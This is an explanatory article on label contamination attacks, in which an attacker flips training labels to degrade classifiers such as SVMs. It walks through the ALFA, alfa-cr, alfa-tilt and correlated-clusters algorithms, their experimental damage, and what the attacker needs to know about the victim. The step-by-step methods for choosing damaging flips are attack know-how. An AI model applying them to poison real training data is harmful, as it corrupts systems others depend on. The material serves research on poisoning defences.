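# Label contamination attacks and the assumption that the attacker knows the victim model

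## What is a label contamination attack, and who can carry one out?

In a label contamination attack, someone changes some of the labels in a machine-learning system's training data but leaves the inputs alone. For example, an attacker might change the labels on spam e-mails to "legitimate" without altering their text. A filter that learns from enough of these labels begins to make the mistakes the attacker wants. The attack is a form of data poisoning, the general name for tampering with the data a model learns from. It is also called label noise, as in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011), and label flips, as in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012). *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, uses the term contamination.

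In *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (2017), Zhao, An and colleagues objected that earlier methods of computing the attack gave the attacker full knowledge of the victim model, the model that will learn from the changed labels. In practice, they pointed out, the victim is usually a black box to the attacker. How much that objection matters depends on how a classifier uses its labels and on what an attacker needs to have before changing any.

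### What a classifier learns from its labels

Supervised training uses labeled examples. In the two-class case, each example i has an input x_i and a label y_i. The input is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the item to classify, such as how often certain words occur in an e-mail. The label is +1 for one class, here spam, and −1 for the other, legitimate mail. From n such pairs, the training algorithm produces a function f that assigns a score to any input, including new ones, and the sign of the score is the prediction. A linear classifier uses the function f(x) = w·x + b, where w contains one weight for each feature and b is a constant. The inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, which separates the inputs classified as spam from those classified as legitimate. This boundary is a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane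 if there are more.

To choose w and b, the algorithm measures how badly a candidate boundary fits the labels. This measure is called the loss, and a common choice is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)). Suppose the current classifier gives a score of −3 to a legitimate e-mail, which has label −1. The product of label and score is 3, so the loss is zero and the e-mail does not cause the algorithm to change the boundary. If the same e-mail is relabelled as spam, the product becomes −3 and the loss rises to 4. The algorithm can now lower its total loss by shifting the boundary towards classifying the e-mail incorrectly. A label contamination attack works entirely through this effect of changed labels on training.

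Fitting every label as closely as possible is a poor policy even without an attacker, because any sample has its accidents. Training therefore adds a penalty on large weights, a practice known as regularisation, and minimises the sum

C · Σ L(y_i, f(x_i)) + ½‖w‖²

where L is the loss and the constant C sets the balance. With a large C the algorithm chases individual labels, wrong ones included. With a small C it prefers a simpler boundary and puts up with more misfits. (The letters vary from paper to paper: Xiao, Xiao and Eckert write γ for this constant and keep C for the attacker's budget.)

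The formula with the hinge loss gives the support vector machine (SVM), the classifier on which researchers first worked out label attacks. Many boundaries may separate two classes, and the SVM's boundary is the one with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training examples. Real classes overlap, so the usual "soft-margin" version allows some examples to sit inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, with a penalty that C determines.

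Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that an SVM's weight vector w is a sum over the training examples, Σ α_i y_i x_i, in which each α_i lies between 0 and C. Examples that are correctly classified and lie beyond the margin have α_i = 0 and don't affect the boundary. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which lie exactly on the margin, and the examples that violate the margin, whose α_i equals C. (Many writers call both groups support vectors.) An e-mail far on the legitimate side of the boundary therefore contributes nothing under its true label. If an attacker flips that label, the e-mail can acquire the full weight C, unless the boundary moves far enough that the e-mail no longer violates the margin. No single example can have a weight above C, whether its label is true or false.

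An SVM can also draw curved boundaries using a kernel, a function that compares two inputs as if they had been mapped into a richer set of features. A flat boundary in that richer set may separate points that a straight line could not separate in the original features.

### The attack in symbols

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert introduced a notation that Zhao and colleagues kept. Each training example gets a flip variable z_i, equal to 1 if the attacker flips its label and 0 if not. The contaminated label is then

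y'_i = y_i(1 − 2z_i)

When z_i = 0 the bracket equals 1 and the label survives. When z_i = 1 the bracket equals −1 and the label changes sign. A budget B limits the attacker to at most B flips, so Σ z_i ≤ B. The victim then trains exactly as before, minimising the same sum with y'_i in place of y_i. There is no break-in to the training code and no tampering with the finished model. (With more than two classes a flip variable is not enough, since the attacker must also decide which wrong label to put in.)

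Every large collection of labels contains unintended errors, but in an attack someone chooses which labels to corrupt. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared the two by simulating different labellers. One flips labels at random. Another is careless and mislabels the hardest cases, which lie nearest the boundary. A third is malicious and mislabels the easiest cases, which lie farthest from it. On small artificial data sets with 100 training examples, 20 random flips hardly changed the SVM's error rate, and the careless labeller did the least harm of all. The malicious labeller raised the error rate. They concluded that learning methods built to withstand random label noise may rest on assumptions that are too optimistic for a deliberate opponent. This is a reasonable inference even from toy data, since such methods don't account for anyone choosing the errors.

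Other forms of poisoning alter the inputs. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives the attacker one limit on changes to features and another on changes to labels. If the attacker can change only labels, the attack is label flipping, and if the attacker can change only features, it is a "clean-label" attack, in which the inputs have shifted slightly but every label is still correct. Many attacks change both. In the usual backdoor attack, as described by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), the attacker adds examples that contain a particular pattern, the trigger, and labels them with a chosen class, so that the trained model later assigns that class to any input containing the trigger.

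Usage varies somewhat. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes label flipping as generating training examples with incorrect or altered labels. This would also cover an attacker who writes new e-mails and mislabels them. Zhao and colleagues use a narrower sense, in which the attacker changes only the labels of existing examples.

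Attacks at test time, or evasion attacks, don't interfere with training. The attacker disguises an input so that a finished model gets it wrong, as when a spammer misspells a telltale word. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) studies both kinds of attack. Its training-time attack changes the label on 5, 10 or 15 per cent of attack samples to "benign" before training, while its test-time attacks change feature values after training. The labels are flipped before validation data, the examples a developer uses to choose between models, are set aside, so the developer has no clean labels to check against. The study's success rates for evasion and label flipping are hard to compare directly, because the evasion rate counts only samples that the model would otherwise have classified correctly, while the label-flipping rate counts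 every attack sample that the contaminated model lets through, including some that a clean model might also have missed.

### Goal, capability and knowledge

A threat model is a description of an attacker. Biggio, Corona and their co-authors define theirs by what the attacker wants, can change, and knows. Later taxonomies keep these three parts and sometimes add others.

The attacker usually targets either availability or integrity. An availability attack lowers the victim's overall accuracy, for example to make a recommendation system useless. An integrity attack causes errors on inputs the attacker has chosen. Zhao and colleagues mention a spammer who wants only certain messages to be classified as regular mail. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, imagine a loan applicant who poisons a lender's training data so that the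 model approves one application. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability attacks do so much damage that they usually show up in routine measures of accuracy. A model that errs on one loan can pass the same checks.

Capability covers which labels the attacker can change, how many, and at what cost. The plain budget B treats all labels alike. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert instead give each label i a cost or risk c_i for flipping it, and the attacker must keep the total Σ c_i z_i within a limit. If every c_i is 1, this reduces to counting flips. Unequal costs are more realistic, since a wrong label on an obvious case is more likely to raise suspicion than one on a borderline case, which looks like an honest mistake. Some attackers can also flip labels in only one direction. In the intrusion-detection study, all flips go from "attack" to "benign", which shrinks one class and enlarges the other.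 Biggio, Corona and their co-authors list this side effect among the things a threat model should state.

Why would anyone outside an organisation be able to touch its labels at all? Ordinary computer security tries to keep outsiders away from a system, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, observe, whereas the people who build data sets often invite them in. Labelling is slow and expensive, and several of the usual ways to get it done cheaply pass through strangers:

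- Crowd workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk label examples for pay.
- Users supply labels as they go along, by reporting messages as spam or rating films.
- Companies buy data from outside vendors, a point of entry that Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, include in their account of how poisoning begins.
- Software assigns labels automatically, as when antivirus signatures decide which files a malware detector will learn to treat as malicious.

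These routes give attackers different degrees of control. A crowd worker or a spam reporter sets labels directly. Someone who submits a file to a threat-intelligence service controls the file but not its label, which is why Vassilev and colleagues use this case to illustrate clean-label poisoning. To contaminate labels there, the attacker would have to interfere with the labelling process. Gupta and colleagues argue that labels are still generally easier to attack than features, because features can be hard to tamper with and label errors are common enough that a few more can go unnoticed.

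An attacker's knowledge of the system is separate from their ability to change its labels. Vassilev and colleagues use the customary scale, on which a white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere between. An engineer who has left the company may know the learning algorithm and its settings but no longer have access to the labels, while a crowd worker may be able to flip labels without knowing what model will be trained on them. Access to the training data can involve both, since reading it is a form of knowledge and changing it is a capability. A survey of attacks on AI systems, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), treats the attacker's goal, control of labels and knowledge as orthogonal dimensions, meaning that a position on one does not determine the position on another.

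Published attacks combine the parts in different ways. One attack described below comes from *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a study of backdoors that an attacker plants by supplying only labels.

| Attack | Goal | Labels the attacker may change | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao, Xiao and Eckert | Availability: the highest possible error rate | Any, up to a total cost | The training data, the learning algorithm and its constant |
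| Zhao and colleagues, against a black-box victim | Availability or integrity | Any, up to B | The training data, but not the victim's algorithm |
| Gupta and colleagues | Integrity: one chosen input | Any, but as few as possible | The training data and the type of model, but not the loss or the training procedure |
| *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* | Integrity: a backdoor | 1,500 of 50,000 | The training images and the trigger |

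The last column shows that people use the word "black-box" loosely. Gupta and colleagues apply it to a victim whose model type the attacker knows. In the backdoor study, the attacker does not in principle need to know the victim's architecture, but in the experiments the attacker's own models share it. All four attackers in the table also have the training inputs. A spam reporter or a crowd worker could flip labels without them, since the reporter sees only one inbox and the worker sees only the batch on the screen.

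## How does an attacker who knows the victim model choose which labels to flip?

Take a training set of six points on a line, at −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, in which each point has the label of its own sign. The victim fits f(x) = wx, a straight line through the origin, by least squares. This means choosing the w that gives the smallest total of squared differences between wx and the labels, and the answer is

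w = Σ x_i y_i / Σ x_i²

With the true labels, w = 12/28. Because w is positive, f(x) has the right sign at all six points, so the classifier makes no errors.

Suppose an attacker can flip three labels. Flipping the labels of 1, −1 and 2 lowers w to 4/28, which is still positive, so the classifier still makes no errors. Flipping those of 3, −3 and 1 gives w = −2/28, and all six predictions are wrong. An attacker who knows that the victim uses least squares can work out that flipping the label at x lowers the numerator of w by 2|x|, and so flip the labels of the points farthest from the origin first. An attacker who picked three labels at random would reverse the classifier in only 6 of the 20 possible cases. In another 8 cases w would be exactly zero, and in the remaining 6 the classifier would still make no errors.

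The same knowledge would not help the attacker against a learner that gives each input the label of the nearest training point. On these six inputs, that learner would make exactly three errors whichever three labels the attacker flipped.

Sorting finds the best flips for least squares because each label adds its own amount to w, whatever the other labels are. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses this property in certain neural networks, where the gap between the scores of two classes is a sum of separate contributions from the training labels. The method ranks the labels by how much flipping each one would narrow the gap, then adds up these amounts from the largest down until the gap closes. No smaller set of flips could close it, because the top-ranked labels give the largest total for any number of flips.

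This shortcut does not work for an SVM. The weight α_i of each training example depends on all the labels, so a single flip can change the effect of every other flip.

### Training inside the attack

In the notation of the previous section, the attacker's problem is to choose the flip variables z_i so as to

maximise Σ L(y, f_z(x)) over the examples (x, y) of a test set,

where f_z is the classifier that minimises C · Σ L(y_i(1 − 2z_i), f(x_i)) + ½‖w‖²,

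and Σ c_i z_i ≤ B.

This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker controls only z. For each z the attacker considers, the victim trains as well as it can on the resulting labels, and only then can the attacker measure the damage. The victim aims for a classifier with a low loss that generalises well, while the attacker aims for the opposite.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert explain that it is ineffective to rank labels by how damaging each flip seems for the current classifier and then work down the list, because any flip may change the classifier and make the list out of date. To be sure of finding the most damaging combination of flips, the attacker would have to retrain the victim on every one. This choice is a bilevel problem, and even the simplest bilevel problems, in which everything is linear, are strongly NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves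 all of them in time that grows only moderately with their size.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried an exhaustive search anyway, to find the true optimum. There are more than 7 × 10^30 ways to choose 20 labels to flip among 300 training examples, and they stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. Checking a billion combinations a second would take more than 200 trillion years.

Even with full knowledge of the victim model and ample computing power, an attacker has to approximate the number of errors on future inputs, because nobody has those inputs yet. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues therefore score a contaminated classifier on the training inputs with their original labels, and they use the hinge loss instead of counting errors. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, object to this kind of substitution. The hinge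 loss is an upper bound on the number of errors. A learner can limit its errors by lowering the bound, but an attacker can raise the bound without causing more errors, for example by making the classifier more wrong about an example it already misclassifies.

### Flipping confident examples in a coordinated way

The earliest method came from Biggio and colleagues in 2011. They avoided the bilevel problem by generating many candidate sets of flips with a rule of thumb, training an SVM on each, and keeping the set that caused the highest test error. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later set out the rule step by step:

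1. Train an SVM on the original labels. This gives each example a weight α_i and a score f(x_i).
2. Compute s_i = y_i f(x_i), which is large when the SVM classifies the example correctly and far from the boundary. Divide all these values by the largest.
3. Make up a random SVM by drawing its weights and its constant b at random, and compute the same quantity for it. Call this r_i.
4. Give each example the value v_i = α_i/C − β₁s_i − β₂r_i, with β₁ and β₂ both set to 0.1, and flip the B labels with the lowest values.
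5. Retrain on the changed labels and record the result.
6. Return to step 3 with a new random SVM, and after a fixed number of trials keep the best set.

The ratio α_i/C runs from 0 to 1, while the other two terms count for only a tenth as much, so examples with α_i = 0, which lie beyond the margin, normally come first. Flipping such an example is likely to put it on the margin or in violation of it, and the new boundary moves closer to it. Flipping an example that already violates the margin adds less, since its weight is at the maximum before the flip.

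The random SVM in step 3 coordinates the flips, which could otherwise pull the boundary in different directions and partly cancel out. The term r_i favours examples that the random boundary classifies correctly. Once their labels are flipped, these examples are all on the wrong side of the random boundary, so they pull the real boundary in a consistent direction. A single random direction may well be a poor choice, so the method tries many.

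Biggio and colleagues called their study preliminary. In the same paper they proposed a noise-robust version of the SVM as a defence.

### ALFA

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert replaced the random trials with an optimisation in 2012. They named it ALFA, for adversarial label flips attack. It gets around the bilevel problem by changing what the attacker measures. Instead of looking at test error, the attacker compares two classifiers on the contaminated labels and minimises

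(loss of the contaminated classifier) − (loss of the original classifier),

with the usual penalty on large weights. The original classifier should find the false labels badly wrong, and the contaminated classifier should fit them well. If both are true, the boundary has moved to a place where the false labels look right, and it will tend to do badly on the true ones. The advantage of this objective is that the two parties no longer pull in opposite directions. The victim's ordinary training makes the first loss small, the attacker's choice of labels makes the second one large, and a single minimisation covers both.

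To carry it out, ALFA includes every training example twice, once with its true label and once with the opposite label. A variable q_i determines which copy counts. It should be 0 or 1, but problems with such all-or-nothing variables are NP-hard in general, so ALFA lets q_i take any value in between. It then alternates between two problems that standard software solves quickly:

1. Train the original SVM and record each example's hinge loss with the label kept, ξ_i, and with the label flipped, ξ'_i. These numbers stay fixed.
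2. Choose q while holding the contaminated classifier fixed. If that classifier's losses are ε_i with the label kept and ε'_i with the label flipped, then flipping example i is worth (ξ'_i − ξ_i) − (ε'_i − ε_i). Picking the most valuable flips within the budget is a linear program, a problem whose objective and limits are all linear. When every flip costs the same, it amounts to sorting.
3. Retrain the contaminated classifier while holding q fixed, with each copy of an example counting in proportion to its share. This is a quadratic program, like ordinary SVM training, and it produces new values of ε_i and ε'_i.
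4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle. Then flip the labels with the largest q_i until the budget runs out.

When step 2 first runs, there is no contaminated classifier, so ALFA sets that classifier's losses to zero. The value of a flip is then ξ'_i − ξ_i, which for correctly classified examples increases with distance from the boundary. ALFA therefore starts by choosing the furthest examples, as the malicious labeller in the previous section did. It improves on that labeller in later rounds.

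The legitimate e-mail with a score of −3 has a loss of 0 under its true label and 4 under the label "spam", so the flip is initially worth 4. If the attacker flips the label and retrains, and the new boundary still gives the e-mail −3, its losses don't change. The flip is now worth 4 − (4 − 0) = 0, and the linear program will use that part of the budget elsewhere. If the new boundary gives the e-mail a score of +1 instead, its loss is 2 under the true label and 0 under the false one. The flip is then worth 4 − (0 − 2) = 6 and stays, because ALFA favors flips where the boundary has moved to fit the false label.

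Neither step raises the objective. The procedure usually settled after 5 to 10 rounds, and on 300 training examples it took about 3 seconds. It can still stop at a set of flips that neither step improves, even if a very different set would do more harm. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert describe their flips as near-optimal, but they had given up on the exhaustive search, so they had no true optimum of that size to compare them with.

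### Relaxed labels, tilted boundaries and clusters of flips

In 2015, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues revised both earlier methods and added two new ones. The first addition, alfa-cr, keeps the original aim of raising the loss on the true labels but treats the labels as continuous quantities. A label need not be −1 or +1 and can take any value in a fixed range. This makes it possible to ask how the damage would change if one label shifted slightly, and to move all the labels a little in the most damaging direction, a method called gradient ascent. (An attack on substitute models also uses gradient ascent.)

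Predicting how the SVM would respond to such a shift is the difficult part. Alfa-cr assumes that a very small shift leaves each example where it was, whether beyond the margin, on it, or in violation of it. The weights of the examples beyond the margin then stay at 0, and those of the violators stay at C. Only the constant b and the weights of the examples on the margin change, and solving a system of linear equations gives the size of those changes. Real steps are large enough to move examples between categories, so the attacker has to update the SVM after each one. At regular intervals, the method converts its continuous labels back into real flips, starting with the labels furthest from their true values. It allows one more flip each time until it reaches the budget.

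Alfa-tilt, the revised version of the 2011 rule, generates candidates in the same way but ranks them by how far the boundary has turned instead of by test error. If the data lie evenly in all directions around a centre, and the original and turned boundaries both pass through it, the two classifiers disagree on a share of inputs equal to the angle between the boundaries divided by 180 degrees. Real data are rarely so even, and Xiao, Biggio and colleagues present the angle as a substitute measure.

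Their formula for alfa-tilt contains what must be a slip. It tells the attacker to maximise

⟨w', w⟩ / (‖w'‖ ‖w‖)

where w is the weight vector before the attack and w' is the one after it. This expression is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when the boundary has not turned at all, 0 after a turn of 90 degrees and −1 after a complete reversal. An attacker who followed the formula literally would choose the flips that turned the boundary least. Demontis, Biggio and colleagues, in *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination* (2017), describe the same attack as maximising the angle, which is what the surrounding explanation in the 2015 paper requires. Anyone implementing alfa-tilt should therefore minimise the cosine.

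The other new method, correlated clusters, searches by trial and error. It starts from several sets that contain one random flip each. For each set, it tries a random selection of single changes, retraining the SVM each time and counting the errors on the original labels. It then makes the change that causes the most errors, adds the resulting set to the collection and discards the worst set. If a set exceeds the budget, the method undoes the flip whose removal leaves the most errors. This approach can find groups of flips that do little harm individually but a lot together, and it counts actual errors, so the objection about the hinge loss does not apply. It is slow, though, because each new set requires about 20 retrainings on average when the budget is 20 flips.

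### How much damage the chosen flips did

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert first tested ALFA on the small artificial data sets they used to compare labellers, again with 20 flips among 100 labels. The points are two-dimensional. In one data set a straight line separates the classes, and in the other a parabola does. They measured the error on 800 other points. Their victims were a linear SVM and an SVM with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x'‖²), where γ now stands for the width setting of the kernel. The value of this kernel is 1 for two identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The three simple strategies are the random, careless and malicious labellers of the previous section, which correspond to random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips. These are the error rates on the test points, in per cent:

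| Classes and victim | No flips | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, linear SVM | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 21.8 |
| Straight line, RBF kernel | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 32.4 |
| Parabola, linear SVM | 23.5 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.5 | 48.0 |
| Parabola, RBF kernel | 5.1 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 40.8 |

ALFA did the most damage in every row. Its lead over furthest-first flips is very large in the last row, 40.8 against 12.9 per cent, but modest with the RBF kernel on the straight-line data. The linear SVM classified the parabolic data poorly even before the attack, because a straight line cannot follow a parabola, and ALFA turned its boundary by almost 90 degrees. Nearest-first flipping did slightly more harm than random flipping in three of these four cases, although Xiao, Xiao and Eckert call it the least effective strategy.

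That description does fit their results on ten real data sets. They measured the percentage of labels an attacker has to flip before the victim's error reaches 50 per cent, the rate of a coin toss on their balanced test sets. They used 100, 200 and 300 training examples per data set and averaged over 60 repetitions. Nearest-first flipping needed a larger share of the labels than random flipping in all 60 combinations of data set, size and kernel. This makes sense because a soft-margin SVM already tolerates misfits close to its boundary.

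In the same experiment, ALFA needed the fewest flips in all 30 cases with the RBF kernel, but in only 14 of 30 with the linear kernel. Furthest-first flipping needed the fewest in 12 of the linear cases, random flipping in 2, and ALFA and furthest-first tied in the other 2. These linear results are weaker than the paper's summary, which credits ALFA with needing fewer flips than the other strategies for both kernels. On the data set "letter" with a linear kernel and 200 training examples, for instance, the attacker needed to flip 18.6 per cent of the labels with ALFA and 17.1 per cent with furthest-first flipping. Against a linear SVM, an attacker who could rank examples by their distance from the boundary often did about as well as one who ran the full optimisation.

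Some of the figures for the RBF kernel are very low. On "covtype", with 100 training examples, ALFA needed to flip only 1.4 per cent of the labels on average to reach 50 per cent error. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert suggest that the kernel spreads the examples thinly through an infinite-dimensional space, so that each label has a large effect on the boundary. But these victims were inaccurate even before the attack. With 200 training examples, the plotted error rates on "covtype" and two other data sets start at 35 per cent or more. ALFA also needed to flip a larger share of the labels when the training set was larger. On "acoustic", the share rose from 2.9 per cent with 100 examples to 7.8 per cent with 300, while against the linear SVM on the same data it stayed at about 17 per cent.

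In 2015, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tested the attacks more fairly by tuning the victim SVM. They drew 500 examples from each of five real data sets and chose the SVM's constant C and kernel width by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, checking on the rest, and rotating the parts. The 2012 paper had set C to 1 everywhere. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, ALFA, alfa-cr, alfa-tilt and correlated clusters brought the error close to 50 per cent, while random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips hardly reached 30 per cent. Correlated clusters did especially well on "dna" and "seismic" with the RBF kernel. ALFA and alfa-tilt achieved similar results on "acoustic" and "ijcnn1" with far less computation.

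These are summaries across data sets, and choosing flips carefully did not always do more damage than flipping at random. In the same paper's artificial example with straight-line classes and a linear SVM, flipping 20 of 200 labels raised the error from 2.25 per cent to 4.875 per cent with ALFA and to 10 per cent with correlated clusters. The random strategy, which kept the best of ten attempts, beat ALFA by reaching 5.5 per cent. Even this strategy requires knowing the victim model, because the attacker has to train it on each attempt to pick the best one.

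### Why an error rate can pass 50 per cent, and why kernels did not help

On some of the 2012 data sets, a large number of furthest-first flips pushed the RBF victim's error above 50 per cent. This does not necessarily make the attack better, because a classifier that is wrong more often than a coin toss still contains information about the right answers. In the six-point example, the classifier with w = −2/28 is wrong every time, and anyone who noticed could reverse its predictions to get a perfect classifier. Furthest-first flipping can produce this outcome because it gives the clearest members of each class the label of the other, and with enough of these flips the victim learns the original distinction in reverse.

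Xiao, Xiao and Eckert observe that ALFA kept the error at about 50 per cent even with large budgets. They attribute this to ALFA accounting for the victim's reaction, while furthest-first flipping uses only the original classifier. An error of 60 per cent would be better for an attacker who wants the highest possible loss, which is the goal of the bilevel problem, but 50 per cent is better for one who wants to leave the victim with nothing usable. Alfa-tilt can also push the error past 50 per cent, since the largest possible angle is a complete reversal. When Demontis and colleagues used it to flip 18 labels in a set of 60 artificial points, the error of an SVM on 40 test points rose from 3 to 60 per cent.

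The 2015 experiments also went against earlier advice from robust statistics, which recommended bounded kernels, such as the RBF kernel, as protection against tampering with training data. That advice concerns attackers who alter inputs. With a linear SVM, such an attacker can increase a training point's pull on the boundary by moving it further out, whereas a bounded kernel limits the influence of any single point, however far away it is. An attacker who only flips labels never moves a point, so this limit gives no protection. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues add that a curved boundary may even be easier to damage, because a few well-placed false labels can bend it locally. In their artificial example with parabolic classes, flipping 10 per cent of the labels with the correlated clusters attack raised the RBF classifier's error from 2.5 to 21.75 per cent.

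In the 2015 experiments, furthest-first flipping worked rather well against linear SVMs but poorly against RBF ones. This is probably because the RBF kernel's value falls with distance, so a mislabeled point deep inside its true class mostly affects the area around it and leaves the distant boundary in place. In a linear SVM, a mislabeled point anywhere affects the whole boundary.

### What became of these methods

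All of these experiments used between 60 and 500 examples. Every method retrains the victim repeatedly, which takes little compute for a small SVM but a lot for a large neural network. The attacks now serve mainly as a baseline. Bal and colleagues, who propose a method of training SVMs to withstand label attacks, still included ALFA and alfa-tilt among their tests in 2025.

The attacker simulated by Bal and colleagues follows nearly the opposite rule from the 2011 heuristic. In each round of training, it lists the examples with the largest weights α_i and flips the labels of a random selection of them, whereas the 2011 rule leaves those examples until last. Bal and colleagues argue that flips far from the boundary are easy to spot and that flipping support vectors does more damage. This is hard to reconcile with the weak results of nearest-first flipping in 2012 and 2015, although the examples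 with the largest weights are not always the nearest, because a badly misclassified example has the maximum weight and may lie far from the boundary. Their attacker also chooses flips again in every round, using the updated weights, while the older methods choose their flips once, before the victim trains.

Neural networks learn in many small steps, which makes the bilevel problem even harder. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) considers an attacker who sits between the data and the server that trains the model and can flip a limited share of the labels at each step. Planning all the flips together to maximise the finished model's loss is impractical, so the attacker plans only one step ahead. At each step, the attacker picks the flips that turn the model's next update as far as possible from the direction that the true labels would give.

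## What does full knowledge include, and why do researchers assume it?

ALFA and similar attacks retrain a copy of the victim model many times before the victim itself is trained. The attacker therefore needs a working copy of the victim's whole training process. "Full knowledge" means having everything that goes into that copy, some of which is much harder to get than the rest.

A calculation by Zhao and colleagues shows where most of the ingredients enter. Their attacker starts with a target weight vector w*, which describes a classifier that errs in the desired way, and tries to turn the victim's weight vector w towards it. The attacker measures success by U, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Each flip variable z_i may take any value between 0 and 1, so the attacker can ask how U would respond to a slight change in one label. For a linear victim, w = Σ α_i y'_i x_i. Zhao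 and colleagues treat the weights α_i as fixed while they take the derivative, and multiplying their partial results together gives

∂U/∂z_i = −2 y_i α_i Σ_j (∂U/∂w_j) x_ij

where x_ij is feature j of example i. The original label is y_i. The numbers x_ij depend on the training inputs and on how the victim turns them into features. The weight α_i comes out of training, so it depends on the loss, the constant C and all the other examples. The last factor, ∂U/∂w_j, depends on w*. In an integrity attack, the attacker learns w* from the inputs that matter to the attacker, and in an availability attack from the training set with every label reversed. An attacker who is wrong about any of these may flip the wrong labels.

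Some mistakes cost more than others, as the six-point example from the previous section shows. The victim fits f(x) = wx by least squares, and the attacker flips the labels of 3, −3 and 1 to make w negative. Suppose the victim also penalises large weights. Then

w = 2C Σ x_i y_i / (2C Σ x_i² + 1)

which is closer to zero but has the same sign as before, so the attacker can ignore C altogether. But suppose the victim replaces each input with its sign before training. Every label now counts equally, any three flips bring w to exactly zero, and the attacker's plan no longer reverses the classifier. Knowing the training inputs matters too. An attacker who had seen only the points 3, −3 and 1 could not tell whether flipping them would be enough, because that depends on the other three points.

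| Part of full knowledge | Where the attack calculation uses it | Could an outsider to a deployed system have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm and loss | In every trial retraining, and so in every α_i | Sometimes, from publications or an informed guess |
| Settings such as C and the kernel | C caps each α_i, and the kernel determines how far a false label's influence reaches | Seldom for certain, but default values are easy to guess |
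| Feature representation | In the numbers x_ij | Often only in part, since companies keep some features secret |
| Training inputs | In every retraining, and as the list of examples to choose from | Usually not, unless the data are public |
| Original labels | As the starting point y_i, and as the standard for counting errors | Usually only those the outsider supplied |
| Test distribution | In the damage the attacker tries to maximise | Nobody has it exactly, but an outsider can often collect similar inputs |
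| Defence | In which labels reach training and how much each one counts | Rarely |

The early attacks do not account for the last item, the defence. They are designed for a victim that trains on every label it receives. If the victim first removes suspicious labels, the attacker faces a different problem and has to compute the flips again.

Biggio and colleagues' 2014 framework for testing SVMs also lists the trained model's parameters and its answers to queries as things an attacker might know. Both are very useful for disguising an input at test time. They are less useful to a label attacker, who chooses which labels to flip before the victim model exists and so has to work out its parameters from the other parts of this knowledge.

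### White, grey and black boxes

In Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST (2025), a white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters, which are settings such as C that the developer fixes before training. The attacker may also know the victim's defences and adapt to them. A black-box attacker may still be able to send the model inputs and see the answers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters, or the whole model but not the training data.

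Researchers use "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares the definitions in several papers on test-time attacks. In one paper, a white-box attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the training data. In another, a white-box attacker knows the model but not the training data, and a third paper calls almost the same attacker grey-box. A fourth describes a "black-box" attack on a model trained on exactly the same data as its white-box one. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping these terms and stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component.

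This would help with label contamination, where Zhao and colleagues' attack on a black-box victim still takes the original training data as input. Cinà and colleagues similarly note that researchers generally call attacks computed on a substitute model black-box, although these attacks assume partial knowledge of the training data, the victim model or both. "Perfect knowledge" can also mislead. When Biggio and colleagues tested attacks on SVMs that were already trained, their perfect-knowledge attacker did not have the training set.

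Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed a more detailed description of the attacker. The name of their FAIL model stands for features, algorithms, instances and leverage, and each part comes with questions for whoever designs an experiment:

- **Features:** Which features could the victim keep secret, and can the attacker see their exact values?
- **Algorithms:** Does the attacker know the type of algorithm, how it trains and the resulting parameters?
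- **Instances:** Does the attacker know all of the training set, some of it, or only enough examples to train a reasonable model?
- **Leverage:** Which features can the attacker change, and what else changes as a result?

Suciu and colleagues give the example of a commercial malware detector. Its architecture may be public, while its training data come from customers' machines. Some of its features may be well known, such as the system calls a program makes, and others undisclosed, such as a reputation score. Neither "white-box" nor "black-box" describes an attacker who knows only the public parts. Suciu and colleagues add that security companies often rely on secret features rather than secret algorithms, whereas research on black-box attacks usually assumes that the attacker doesn't know the algorithm.

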